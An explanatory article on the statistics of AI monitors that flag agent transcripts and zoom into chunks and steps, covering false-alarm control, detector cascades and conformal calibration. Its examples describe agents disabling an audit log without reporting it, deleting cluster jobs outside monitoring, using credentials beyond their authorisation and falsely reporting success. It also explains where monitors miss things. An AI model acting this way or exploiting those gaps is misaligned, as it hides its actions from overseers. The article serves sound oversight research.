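# Controlling False Alarms When AI Monitors Search Inside Flagged Transcripts

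## How an AI monitor flags a transcript and then searches inside it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It writes a message, runs a command or edits a file, then reads the result and continues. A transcript is the full record of one task, including every message, action and tool result. Companies that run many agents can't have people read every transcript, so they use a second AI model, called a monitor, to flag the ones that look suspicious. A flag on a whole transcript doesn't show where the problem is, so the monitor can test parts of the transcript, and then parts of those parts. Each extra test is another chance to flag something harmless or miss the real problem. Statisticians have had methods for running many tests at once since the early 1950s, and much of that work applies here.

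In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow nightly build, and the agent takes 64 steps. At step 43 it turns off the audit log of a deployment server, which nobody asked for, and it doesn't mention this in its closing summary. The monitor reads the whole transcript and flags it. It then splits the transcript into eight chunks of eight steps, tests each chunk and flags only the sixth, which covers steps 41 to 48. It tests those eight steps one at a time, flags step 43 and passes it to a human reviewer. The monitor runs 17 tests in total (one on the transcript, eight on chunks and eight on steps), and the reviewer has one step to read instead of 64.

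In this example, the search worked. But the monitor could also have flagged chunk 3, because the agent deleted a directory of temporary files at step 19, and the reviewer would then have received a second, harmless step. Or the monitor could have flagged the transcript, missed chunk 6 and reported only step 19. The reviewer would then have looked at step 19, found nothing wrong and closed the case, even though the monitor was right to flag the transcript.

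### Monitoring in practice

Most published practice is offline monitoring, in which the monitor reads actions after the agent has carried them out and so can't intercept them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes human reviewers examining whatever the monitors flag, judging whether it is concerning and deciding what to do about it. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about how they do this.

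Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for the model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives figures for the company's own pipeline. Two monitors read transcripts first. One sees only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and covers all such output with extended thinking from the most common agent scaffolds (the software that lets a model act). The other also sees the prompt, and reads 25% of the exchanges in those scaffolds in which the agent takes an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything. At a 25% sampling rate, the monitor will nearly always read some of the actions in a transcript that has dozens of them.

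The first monitor flags 1.2% of the internal traffic it reads, and the second flags about 1%. A second stage then discards 95% of the second monitor's flags, leaving roughly one exchange in 2,000. From what remains, a summarization tool gives a researcher about 30 transcript summaries a week. Across the whole pipeline, people read on the order of 50 trajectories (roughly, transcripts) a week by hand. Reviewers escalate these "as needed", but Anthropic gives no number for escalations.

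The number of transcripts people review has not grown much since. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next risk report on ai.rud.is, again gives about 50 trajectories a week. It also describes an agent that deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster while running entirely outside the monitoring. Staff learned of it from the missing jobs. At the end of August, the company extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If the monitors read more and people read about as much as before, each false alarm does more harm, because it takes up one of the roughly 50 human reviews available each week.

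False alarms may also wear down reviewers. The same August post reports that reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, as false positives. As a result, the flawed environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic doesn't say why the reviewers dismissed the flags. One plausible reason is that earlier flags had turned out to be false alarms, but this is only a guess.

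A one-off review of human conversations shows how few flags can remain after inspection. For eleven months Anthropic had let outside contractors use its models without the usual filters for biological weapons. It later ran a model over everything the contractors had typed, in about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. According to ai.rud.is, 62 were left once the company had also excluded the other red-teamers (people whose job is to provoke bad behaviour), and it found no evidence of concerning misuse in those. Not all 1,197 flags were errors, because the model had instructions to look for content such as a red-teamer's request for a pathogen recipe. Whether a flag is false depends on what the monitor is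 meant to look for, not on whether the user's intent was innocent.

Neither company has published enough for an outsider to judge the whole chain. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts built to contain the harmful actions a misaligned AI might take) but not how often those transcripts get past the later filters to a human. The April report does include one small trial of this, with five planted transcripts. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

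The summarization tool is the closest thing in published practice to a search through levels. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues built it to monitor a new feature that let Claude, Anthropic's model, operate a computer by clicking and typing, and described it in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025). A model first summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt with its completion. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), while its summary takes a few hundred and covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt. A second pass summarizes the summaries, usually those of one user, into a report that describes the pattern of use, assigns it to a tier of harm and cites representative interactions.

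A human reviewer first reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the interactions it cites and a random sample of the others. The random sample matters because it is the only part of what the reviewer reads that the model did not pick.

Human raters judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough to decide about harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues give no such figure for the second-level summaries, which they call highly reliable based on their experience using them. Outside Anthropic, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, found that monitors of such agents were 77% accurate on average and that hierarchical summarization improved monitoring by up to 13%. They still considered the monitoring unreliable.

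### The tree of tests

In the 64-step case, the search follows a fixed tree with the whole transcript at the top, its eight chunks below, and the 64 single steps at the bottom, eight under each chunk. The tree has 73 nodes, each with one possible test. A segment is any contiguous part of the transcript, whether a chunk or a step. Zooming in means testing the parts of the transcript or a chunk because the monitor flagged the whole. The search ran only 17 of the 73 tests because it zoomed in this way.

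A node is clean if it contains nothing the monitor looks for. The null hypothesis of each node's test is that the node is clean, and the monitor flags the node when the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. Flagging a clean node is a false alarm, and failing to flag a node that isn't clean is a miss.

One rule ties the nodes together: a parent is clean exactly when all its children are clean. With the disabled audit log at step 43 and nothing else amiss, three nodes are not clean, namely step 43, chunk 6 and the transcript. The other 70 are. (The rule leaves out harm that no single part shows, such as a click farm, where every click looks like ordinary software testing. That needs separate treatment.)

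Under this rule, when the monitor flags a clean chunk, any step it then flags inside that chunk is also a false alarm. Suppose it flags chunk 3, which is clean. All eight of its steps are clean too, so the best outcome of testing them is that all eight pass. A correct flag on chunk 6, by contrast, means only that at least one of its eight steps is bad, and here the other seven are fine.

The monitor never tests most of the steps individually. When chunks 1 to 5, 7 and 8 pass, their 56 steps are cleared by seven chunk-level tests. If the monitor fails to flag chunk 6, it never tests step 43 individually, even if that step would have looked obviously suspicious by itself.

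A flag can also be correct for a bad reason. If the monitor flagged the whole transcript because of the deleted files at step 19, the flag still counts as correct, since the transcript does contain a bad step. In the tree, a verdict counts as correct if it is true, whatever prompted it. So a monitor can have an excellent record on whole transcripts and still be poor at finding the bad step.

### Error rates on the 64-step case

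The false alarm rate of a test is the probability that it flags a clean item. For whole pipelines, people often estimate this rate by the share of ordinary traffic that gets flagged, assuming that nearly all of that traffic is harmless. Anthropic labels its figure of about 1% "lower is better", presumably for this reason. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 100 out of 10,000 clean transcripts, twice what the reviewers read in a week.

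The miss rate is the probability that a test fails to flag something that isn't clean. If the step test has a miss rate of 20%, it lets through one in five steps like step 43. A monitor gives each segment a score and flags those above some threshold, so moving the threshold to lower either the miss rate or the false alarm rate raises the other. In the April report, the first stage of the pipeline flagged single exchanges from two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted cluster jobs en masse, but the pipeline as a whole missed both incidents.

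A p-value puts the results of different tests on a common scale. When the thing tested is clean, its p-value is at or below t with probability at most t, for any threshold t. Suppose the test on step 43 returns 0.03. A clean step would get a p-value that low at most 3% of the time. Flagging every step with a p-value of 0.05 or less therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

Step 43's score of 0.03 does not mean it has a 3% chance of being clean, and on a long transcript the actual chance can be very different. The other 63 steps are all clean. If the monitor tested them all, up to two (63 × 0.03 = 1.89) would be expected to score 0.03 or lower by luck. A reviewer who knows only that some step out of 64 scored 0.03 should therefore consider luck quite a likely explanation.

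A monitor that tests many steps of a transcript faces the multiple testing problem. If it tests all 64 steps of an entirely clean transcript at the 5% level, it will raise 3.2 false alarms on average. The probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate (FWER). Here it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, if the tests are independent.

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of m hypotheses at level α/m. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) note in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* that this keeps the FWER at or below α. The tests don't need to be independent. For 64 steps and α = 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.00078, and step 43's p-value of 0.03 is almost forty times too large to pass. Monitors usually need strong control, meaning that the limit holds regardless of which steps are bad and how many there are. Weak control guarantees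 the limit only when the whole transcript is clean. That isn't enough here, because a search inside a bad transcript can still flag a clean step.

Benjamini and Hochberg thought the FWER stricter than many problems require, and proposed to limit the proportion of errors among the findings. Write R for the number of flags and V for the number of those that are false alarms. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of V/R over repeated use, with V/R set to zero whenever there are no flags:

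FDR = E[V/R], where V/R = 0 if R = 0.

If the monitor flags step 43 and three clean steps, V/R is 3/4 for that transcript. On a wholly clean transcript, any flag makes V/R equal to 1, so the FDR equals the FWER. On other transcripts, the FDR is less than or equal to the FWER.

How much smaller the FDR is than the FWER depends on how many bad steps there are to find. With one bad step among 64, a single false alarm makes at least half of the flags false. The FWER can therefore be at most twice the FDR, so limiting the FDR to 5% also limits the FWER to 10%. The more lenient FDR standard thus helps little within one transcript that has one fault. It helps much more across a week's worth of transcripts with many real problems, where a few false leads do limited damage.

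A reviewer looking at a flagged transcript would probably want to know what share of flags is false when there are any, rather than the FDR. No procedure can keep that share below a useful limit in every situation. Benjamini and Hochberg explain that when everything is clean, every flag is false, so the share is 1 whenever there are flags. The FDR can be kept below a limit because it counts occasions without flags as zeros. For example, if a 10% limit is applied each week, a monitor that reads only clean transcripts will raise no flags in at least nine weeks out of ten, but all its flags in the other weeks will be false.

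### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The 1995 paper also gave a procedure for staying under such a limit. Suppose a monitor tests five chunks, obtains the p-values 0.055, 0.72, 0.004, 0.30 and 0.045, and has to keep the FDR at or below q = 0.10. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and assigns each a threshold equal to its rank times q divided by the number of tests. Here the thresholds are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10.

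| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.06 | yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.08 | no |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.10 | no |

The procedure then starts at the bottom of the table and moves up until a p-value meets its limit. The first that does is 0.055, at rank 3. The procedure flags that chunk and every chunk with a smaller p-value, three in all. The chunk at 0.045 exceeds its own limit but is flagged because the chunk below it in the table meets its limit. Bonferroni at the same 10% would have used a limit of 0.02 for all five chunks and flagged only one.

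The second row is flagged because the procedure chooses one threshold for all the rows and flags everything at or below it. If that threshold is a, there should be at most 5a false alarms on average, and dividing 5a by the number of flags gives a rough estimate of the share that are false. At a = 0.045 there are two flags and the estimate is 0.225/2, or about 0.11, which is too high. At a = 0.055 there are three flags, including the second row, and the estimate is 0.275/3, or about 0.09, which is acceptable. At a = 0.30 there are four flags and the estimate is 1.5/4, or 0.375, which is far too high. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure always picks the threshold with the most flags among those whose estimate is at most q.

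They also prove that when the p-values are independent, the FDR is at most q times the fraction of hypotheses that are clean, which is never more than q. If two of the five chunks are bad, this bound is 0.06. Their example is a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. At 5%, Bonferroni accepts three differences between the treatments. The new procedure also accepts a fourth, the lower death rate (p = 0.0095, against a limit of 0.013), which the trial's investigators had announced without correcting for multiple comparisons.

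Zooming in violates that proof's assumptions. The tests on chunk 6 and step 43 use some of the same text, so their p-values are hardly independent. The proof also requires the hypotheses to be known in advance, a condition the paper mentions only briefly. In the 64-step case, the monitor tested steps 41 to 48 only because chunk 6 had looked suspicious, and chunk 6 had looked suspicious because of what was in those steps.

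In an extreme case, the monitor flags a chunk exactly when the lowest p-value among its eight steps is 0.01 or less. Chunk 3 is clean, but the file deletion at step 19 happens to have a p-value of 0.008, so the monitor opens the chunk. It then tests step 19 at the 5% level and is certain to flag it. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, run on the eight steps with q = 0.10, would also flag it, because its limit at rank 1 is 0.0125 and every opened chunk has a step below that. Every clean chunk that the monitor opens therefore produces at least one false alarm, despite the nominal error rates of 5% and 10%. If the p-values of 64 clean steps are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the monitor opens at least one clean chunk about 47% of the time.

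Real monitors choose chunks somewhat less crudely, and their step tests add some new evidence, so the true error rate after a flag will usually lie between the printed figure and 100%. The thresholds alone don't determine where in that range it falls. It remains to establish what error guarantee can apply to the step the monitor finally identifies, such as step 43, when earlier results decided which tests it ran.

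## How false alarms and misses add up from level to level

A monitor that zooms in combines its tests in two ways. Every test along a branch has to flag, so the reviewer sees step 43 only if the monitor flags the transcript, then chunk 6, then the step itself. Within a flagged segment, a flag on any one part is enough to continue the search into that part. Requiring every test to flag reduces false alarms but misses more real problems, and accepting a flag on any part has the opposite effect. The error rates of the whole search depend on both rules, and the error rates of the separate tests aren't enough to calculate them.

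### Checks that must all agree

Suppose a second check examines only what a first check flagged, and a reviewer sees only what both flag. For a clean item,

P(both flag) = P(first flags) × P(second flags, given that the first flagged).

Each further check adds one more factor to the product, the probability that it flags given that all the earlier ones did. This product rule always holds. Measuring each check separately on ordinary clean items and multiplying the results works only if the checks err independently.

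Suppose that 10% of clean steps look alarming, perhaps because they delete files, and that each check flags half of these and no other clean steps. Measured separately, each check has a false alarm rate of 5%, so the shortcut gives 5% × 5% = 0.25% for the pair. But the second check receives only alarming steps, and it flags half of those. The true rate is therefore 5% × 50% = 2.5%, ten times the shortcut's estimate. The estimate is too low because both checks raise false alarms on the same kind of step, even though neither copies the other's verdicts.

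Detection rates also multiply from level to level. If the monitor catches 90% of the bad nodes it reaches at each of three levels (transcript, chunk and step), it finds 0.9³, or 73%, of the bad steps. To find 90% of them, it would need to catch about 96.5% at each level. Each extra level lowers the overall detection rate, but monitors miss dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts, which is a reason to split them.

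Shared difficulty improves detection only slightly. Suppose half of all bad steps are obvious at every level, and each test independently catches 80% of the other half. Each test alone then detects 90% of bad steps, and the chain of three detects 76%, compared with 73% if all misses were independent. This gain is small compared with the tenfold increase in false alarms.

Computer vision researchers used this arithmetic to build detectors long before language models existed. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones proposed chains of simple classifiers for rare targets such as faces. They trained each classifier for a very high detection rate, accepting a moderate false alarm rate. Twenty stages that each keep 99.9% of the faces and half of the non-faces they receive would find 98% of the faces and pass about one non-face in a million.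 This is hard to achieve because the last stage must reject half of the non-faces that the nineteen earlier stages let through.

### The two stages of auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for a chain of this kind in its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code used to need the user's approval to run most commands, and users approved 93% of these requests. In auto mode, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), a two-stage classifier decides instead. Unlike an offline monitor, the classifier judges each action before it runs. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, and reasons before it answers. An action is blocked only if both stages flag it.

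Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Error measured | Stage one | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a credential it happened to find.

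The product rule gives stage two's error rates on the actions that stage one passes to it. Out of 10,000 clean actions, stage one flags 850 and both stages flag 40, so stage two wrongly flags 40/850, or 4.7%, of the clean actions it receives and removes the other 95% of the false alarms. Adding stage two lowers detection of overeager actions from 93.4% to 83%, so stage two misses 1 − 83/93.4, or 11%, of the overeager actions it receives. It misses 4% of the synthetic leaks it receives.

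Anthropic doesn't report how stage two would perform alone on all traffic. Its false alarm rate would be at least 0.4%, since it flagged everything that the two stages blocked together. If the rate were 0.5%, multiplying it by stage one's 8.5% would give about 0.04%, a tenth of the actual combined rate.

The figures for misses are much less certain than those for false alarms. Nine misses out of 52 is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% figure is presumably an average over several runs, since 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions.) The 52 actions also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may well miss more often.

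### What 0.4% means over a session

An agent that takes 200 actions gives the classifier 200 chances to raise a false alarm. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%, if the errors were independent.

The average number of false alarms is 0.8 per session (200 × 0.004), whether or not the errors are independent. But the share of sessions affected could be as low as 0.4%, if the classifier blocked everything in a few sessions and nothing in the rest, or as high as 80%, if no session had more than one false alarm. The more the errors cluster, the fewer sessions they affect and the more false alarms each of those sessions has.

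Clustering matters because auto mode stops and calls in the user after three denials in a row, or 20 in total. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, independent errors would produce three false alarms in a row in roughly one 200-action session in 80,000. If each false alarm instead had a 50% chance of being followed by another, and the overall rate stayed the same, three in a row would happen in about one session in ten.

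Errors are likely to cluster within a session because the classifier bases every decision partly on the same user messages and agent tool calls. If the user's request was vaguely worded, the classifier may misjudge every action that depends on it. The two stages share even more text, since their prompts differ only in the final instruction, so a phrase that misleads stage one is likely to mislead stage two.

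Using a different model for the second look would probably help, but less than if the two models' errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. By a standard formula, n judges with average correlation ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these ten are worth about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.39, at which nine judges are worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges would be less than one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even different kinds of judge made the same mistakes, and that passing hard cases from one kind to the other helped little. These results come from general evaluation tasks, so the correlations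 could be different for monitors of agents.

### Later figures

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports new miss rates but no new false alarm rate on real traffic. On synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had a denial in about 10% of its sessions. That is well below 55%, but it doesn't prove that errors cluster, because independent errors at a rate of 0.4% would also give a session of 26 actions a 10% chance of a denial. Some of Gusto's denials were also presumably correct.

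The same article gives unusually complete numbers for two checks on the same items. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Both checks stopped 137 commands, so a chain that required both would have caught 13.0%, slightly more than the 12.1% that the shortcut gives. Professional reviewers of flagged transcripts should do far better than testers clicking through prompts, but a chain that requires every check to agree still can't catch more than its weakest check catches alone.

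A harmful action can also escape because it is never reviewed. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI describes a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox (a restricted environment) without review, and the reviewer denied seven of the other 720. It therefore denied 1% of reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions. Similarly, the reviewer's 90.3% detection rate for synthetic overeager actions applies only to actions that reach it.

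In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both factors for auto mode. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a cluster shared with other users. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions. Only 91 reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. The classifier blocked 27 of those 91, so overall detection was 64% × 30%, or 19%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked, or 32%. That is 80 times the rate on Anthropic's own traffic, though these tasks were designed to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

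Ji and colleagues also found evidence that false alarms depend on the setting. Auto mode blocked 9% of safe actions when the request concerned a low-impact environment, such as a development queue, and 35% when it concerned a high-impact one, such as a production queue. A session usually stays in one environment, so this difference alone would make false alarms cluster in certain sessions. A false alarm rate measured on a mix of the two would be too high for low-impact environments and too low for high-impact ones.

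A second check does much better when it has new evidence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command. Auto mode, run with an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked 3.9% of the twins, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the approving model a report of what changed. It blocked 1.0% of the twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Without that report, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of the twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

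So a test on a single step is probably more useful if it checks something the test on the chunk didn't, such as the contents of a script the agent ran. But new evidence isn't enough by itself. When Wu and colleagues gave the report to a weaker approving model, false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

### False flags that open more tests

In a tree, a false alarm also leads to further tests. Suppose the monitor has flagged a clean node. It opens the node's b children, which are all clean, and flags each with probability a, so it raises ab false flags on average. Each of these opens b more clean children, which gives (ab)² false flags on average two levels down. In general, one false flag leads to an average of

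(ab)^d

false flags d levels below it. Averages add up even when events are dependent, so this formula doesn't require the children's errors to be independent. It does require a to be the false alarm rate among children of a falsely flagged parent, at every level.

With ten children per node, the result depends heavily on a. The last two columns give the probability of at least one false flag at each level, and calculating that probability does require independence.

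| Levels down | Average, a = 0.05 | Average, a = 0.2 | At least one, a = 0.05 | At least one, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 8 | 9% | 85% |

With ten children and a false alarm rate of 5%, a false alarm leads to fewer than one further false flag on average, however deep the tree goes. At 20%, the average number of false flags doubles at every level, so after three levels the original false alarm has led to 14 more, eight of them on single steps. The threshold is ab = 1, which means a = 10% with ten children and 12.5% in the eight-way tree of the 64-step case. Mathematicians call this a branching process.

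Keeping ab below 1 is harder than the test's stated rate suggests, because a segment of a flagged whole is more likely to be flagged than that rate implies. For the earlier monitor that chose chunks by their lowest step p-value, ab is at least 1, even though the stated rate would give 8 × 0.05 = 0.4.

Correct flags also lead to false ones. When the monitor opens a node that contains one bad child out of ten, it also tests nine clean ones. Following a single bad step down through three levels therefore raises, on average, 9a false flags at each level, and these can lead to more at the levels below. At the bottom, the reviewer receives the bad step along with an average of 9a(1 + ab + (ab)²) clean ones, which is about 0.8 at a = 0.05 and 12.6 at a = 0.2.

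Stricter thresholds keep ab small but make the monitor miss more. To find 90% of bad steps in the ten-way tree with three levels of tests, the test at each level must catch 96.5% of bad nodes while flagging fewer than 10% of the clean children it opens. Auto mode's stage two has a 4.7% false alarm rate on what it receives, which is low enough, but it catches only 89% of overeager actions.

### When bad transcripts are rare

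The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of transcripts that are bad. Suppose 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. That makes 1,089 flags, of which about 8% are correct. The other 92% lead the monitor to search inside clean transcripts.

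Whether zooming in improves that 8% depends on the branching formula. The table below shows the results for the 1,089 flagged transcripts at each level of the eight-way tree, assuming each bad transcript has one bad step and detection is 90% at every level.

| Level | Correct flags | False flags, a = 0.05 | Share correct | False flags, a = 0.2 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 999 | 8.3% |
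| Chunk | 81 | 431 | 15.8% | 1,724 | 4.5% |
| Step | 73 | 201 | 26.6% | 2,872 | 2.5% |

With a = 0.05, the search triples the share of flags that are correct but loses 17 of the 90 problems that the monitor had already detected. With a = 0.2, it lowers the share. Each level keeps 90% of the correct flags, so the share can rise only if false flags shrink faster. A looser threshold would normally catch more bad nodes too, but even if it caught all of them below the transcript level, the final share at a = 0.2 would be only 3%.

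Real detectors can be wrong half the time even when the problem is fairly common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, where an agent reports finishing a task but the records show it didn't. An airline agent might confirm a refund that doesn't exist. The main data were 9,876 transcripts of simulated customer service by agents from eight model families. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words in the transcripts to tell the 616 false successes from the 8,146 real ones.

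When the classifier flagged 5% of transcripts, it found 51% of the false successes, and 28% of its flags were wrong. At 10%, it found 72%, and half of its flags were wrong. At 20%, it found 89%, and 69% were wrong.

About 7% of the transcripts in that comparison were false successes. At the 10% flag rate, the classifier's false alarm rate is roughly 5%. If only 1 transcript in 1,000 were a false success and the classifier's false alarm and miss rates stayed the same, about 1.3% of its flags would be correct, down from 50%.

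Advani also reports that the best language model judge found only 13% of false successes at a 10% flag rate, with 58% of its flags correct. These numbers don't fit a base rate of 7%, at which 13% detection would make only about 9% of the flags correct. They roughly fit the smaller set that Advani built to test the judges, in which nearly half of the relevant transcripts were false successes. Flagging a tenth of such a set can catch at most about 21% of its false successes, so comparing 72% with 13% is probably unfair to the judge. The judge still seems to be worse, because it ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real success 64% of the time, against about 83% for the classifier.

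## Turning a monitor's scores into calibrated evidence

The calculations so far took each test's false alarm rate as given. But a monitor produces a score, such as 8 out of 10 for suspicion, and the false alarm rate from flagging at 8 depends on how often clean steps score 8 or more. The rate is 0.5% if one clean step in 200 scores that high, and 20% if one in five does. We can't work out this rate from the score alone, so we have to run the monitor on steps that reviewers have already found clean.

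Asking the monitor for a probability doesn't solve the problem, even if its probabilities are accurate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a verifier, a model that estimates whether an agent will complete its task correctly. The verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are correct. Someone who wants at most 1% false alarms might reject every run with a chance of 1% or less. Out of 20,000 runs, 199 succeed: 99 of the 19,800 with the low estimate and 100 of the other 200. The rule rejects 99 of the 199 successful runs, so its false alarm rate is about 50%.

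A classifier that ranks cases well can still fail at a strict threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested classifiers that read an agent's activations (the numbers a model computes while producing its output) to predict whether the agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result. One classifier ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time. At a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. This can happen because the ranking figure averages over all pairs of cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few safe cases with the highest scores.

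### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value shows where a new score ranks among the scores of clean items. If the new item scores s, and the n clean items in the calibration set score s₁, …, sₙ, then

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

Suppose the company has 199 clean steps, each picked at random from a different clean transcript. One scored 10, one scored 9 and three scored 8. Step 43 scores 8, so five calibration scores are at least as high, and p = 6/200 = 0.03. For an agent that routinely deletes files, 29 of the 199 clean steps might score 8 or more, and the same score would give p = 30/200 = 0.15.

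The proof that this is a valid p-value assumes only exchangeability, meaning that if the new step is clean, every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. Without ties, a clean step's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank. If it is the k-th highest, k − 1 calibration scores exceed it and p = k/(n + 1). So p takes each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 with equal probability, and it falls at or below t with probability at most t. Ties can only raise p, because the formula counts a tied calibration score as at least as high as the new one, so this bound still holds.

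This argument holds regardless of how good the monitor is. Even a monitor that gives random scores would have valid p-values, though they would be useless. But the calibration steps must be new to the monitor. If the company tuned the monitor's prompt on them until they looked innocent, the new step is no longer exchangeable with them.

With n clean calibration steps, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.005 when n is 199. The Bonferroni threshold for 64 steps was 0.00078, so no step could pass it, however suspicious, unless the company had at least 1,279 clean calibration steps.

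Coarse scores make this worse. One of the 199 clean steps scored 10, so even a perfect 10 gets p = 2/200 = 0.01. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a monitor that sorts an agent's progress into a limited number of risk states, had this problem. With a false alarm limit of 10%, it raised no alerts in 25 of 48 runs because successful calibration transcripts had reached the highest-risk state too often. In an earlier version of the code, rounding let tied scores pass the threshold, which inflated the false alarm rate in several runs. A finer score, such as the average of several readings, reduces ties.

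The 5% false alarm rate in a conformal test is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected, but the company will use a single set for every transcript. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the actual false alarm rate across calibration sets. With 199 clean items and a threshold of 5%, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points and is above 7% for roughly one calibration set in ten.

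They also show how to raise the p-values so that, for 90% of calibration sets, the false alarm rate stays within its limit at every threshold. With 1,000 calibration items, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. This adjustment has a modest effect at a 5% threshold but a large one at the very small thresholds needed for a search through many steps.

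### Why each level needs its own calibration scores

In the example, 2.5% of clean steps score 8 or more. Suppose the monitor gives each chunk and transcript the highest score of any step in it. If the steps were independent, about 18% of clean eight-step chunks and 80% of clean 64-step transcripts would score at least 8. Comparing a transcript's score of 8 with the scores of single steps would give p = 0.03, even though about 80% of clean transcripts would score that high.

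A longer transcript contains more that could look suspicious, even if the monitor reads it all at once instead of taking the maximum score across its parts. Transcripts should therefore be compared with clean transcripts, chunks with clean chunks and steps with clean steps. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks claims made by AI agents running an electricity grid, similarly sorts claims into six classes and calibrates each separately, because the scores behave differently in each class.

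Steps from the same transcript share a user, a task and an environment, so a calibration set built from all 64 steps of each of a few clean transcripts is effectively small and provides little information about a new transcript. Picking one step per transcript avoids this problem but requires many more transcripts.

The p-value of a clean step may be too low if the step comes from a bad transcript. Step 42, where the agent logs in to the deployment server, may be harmless but look alarming next to step 43. Its score is compared with the scores of steps from wholly clean transcripts, which have no such neighbours. P-values may also be too low for steps that the monitor tests only because it flagged their transcript. Those steps should be compared with steps from falsely flagged transcripts.

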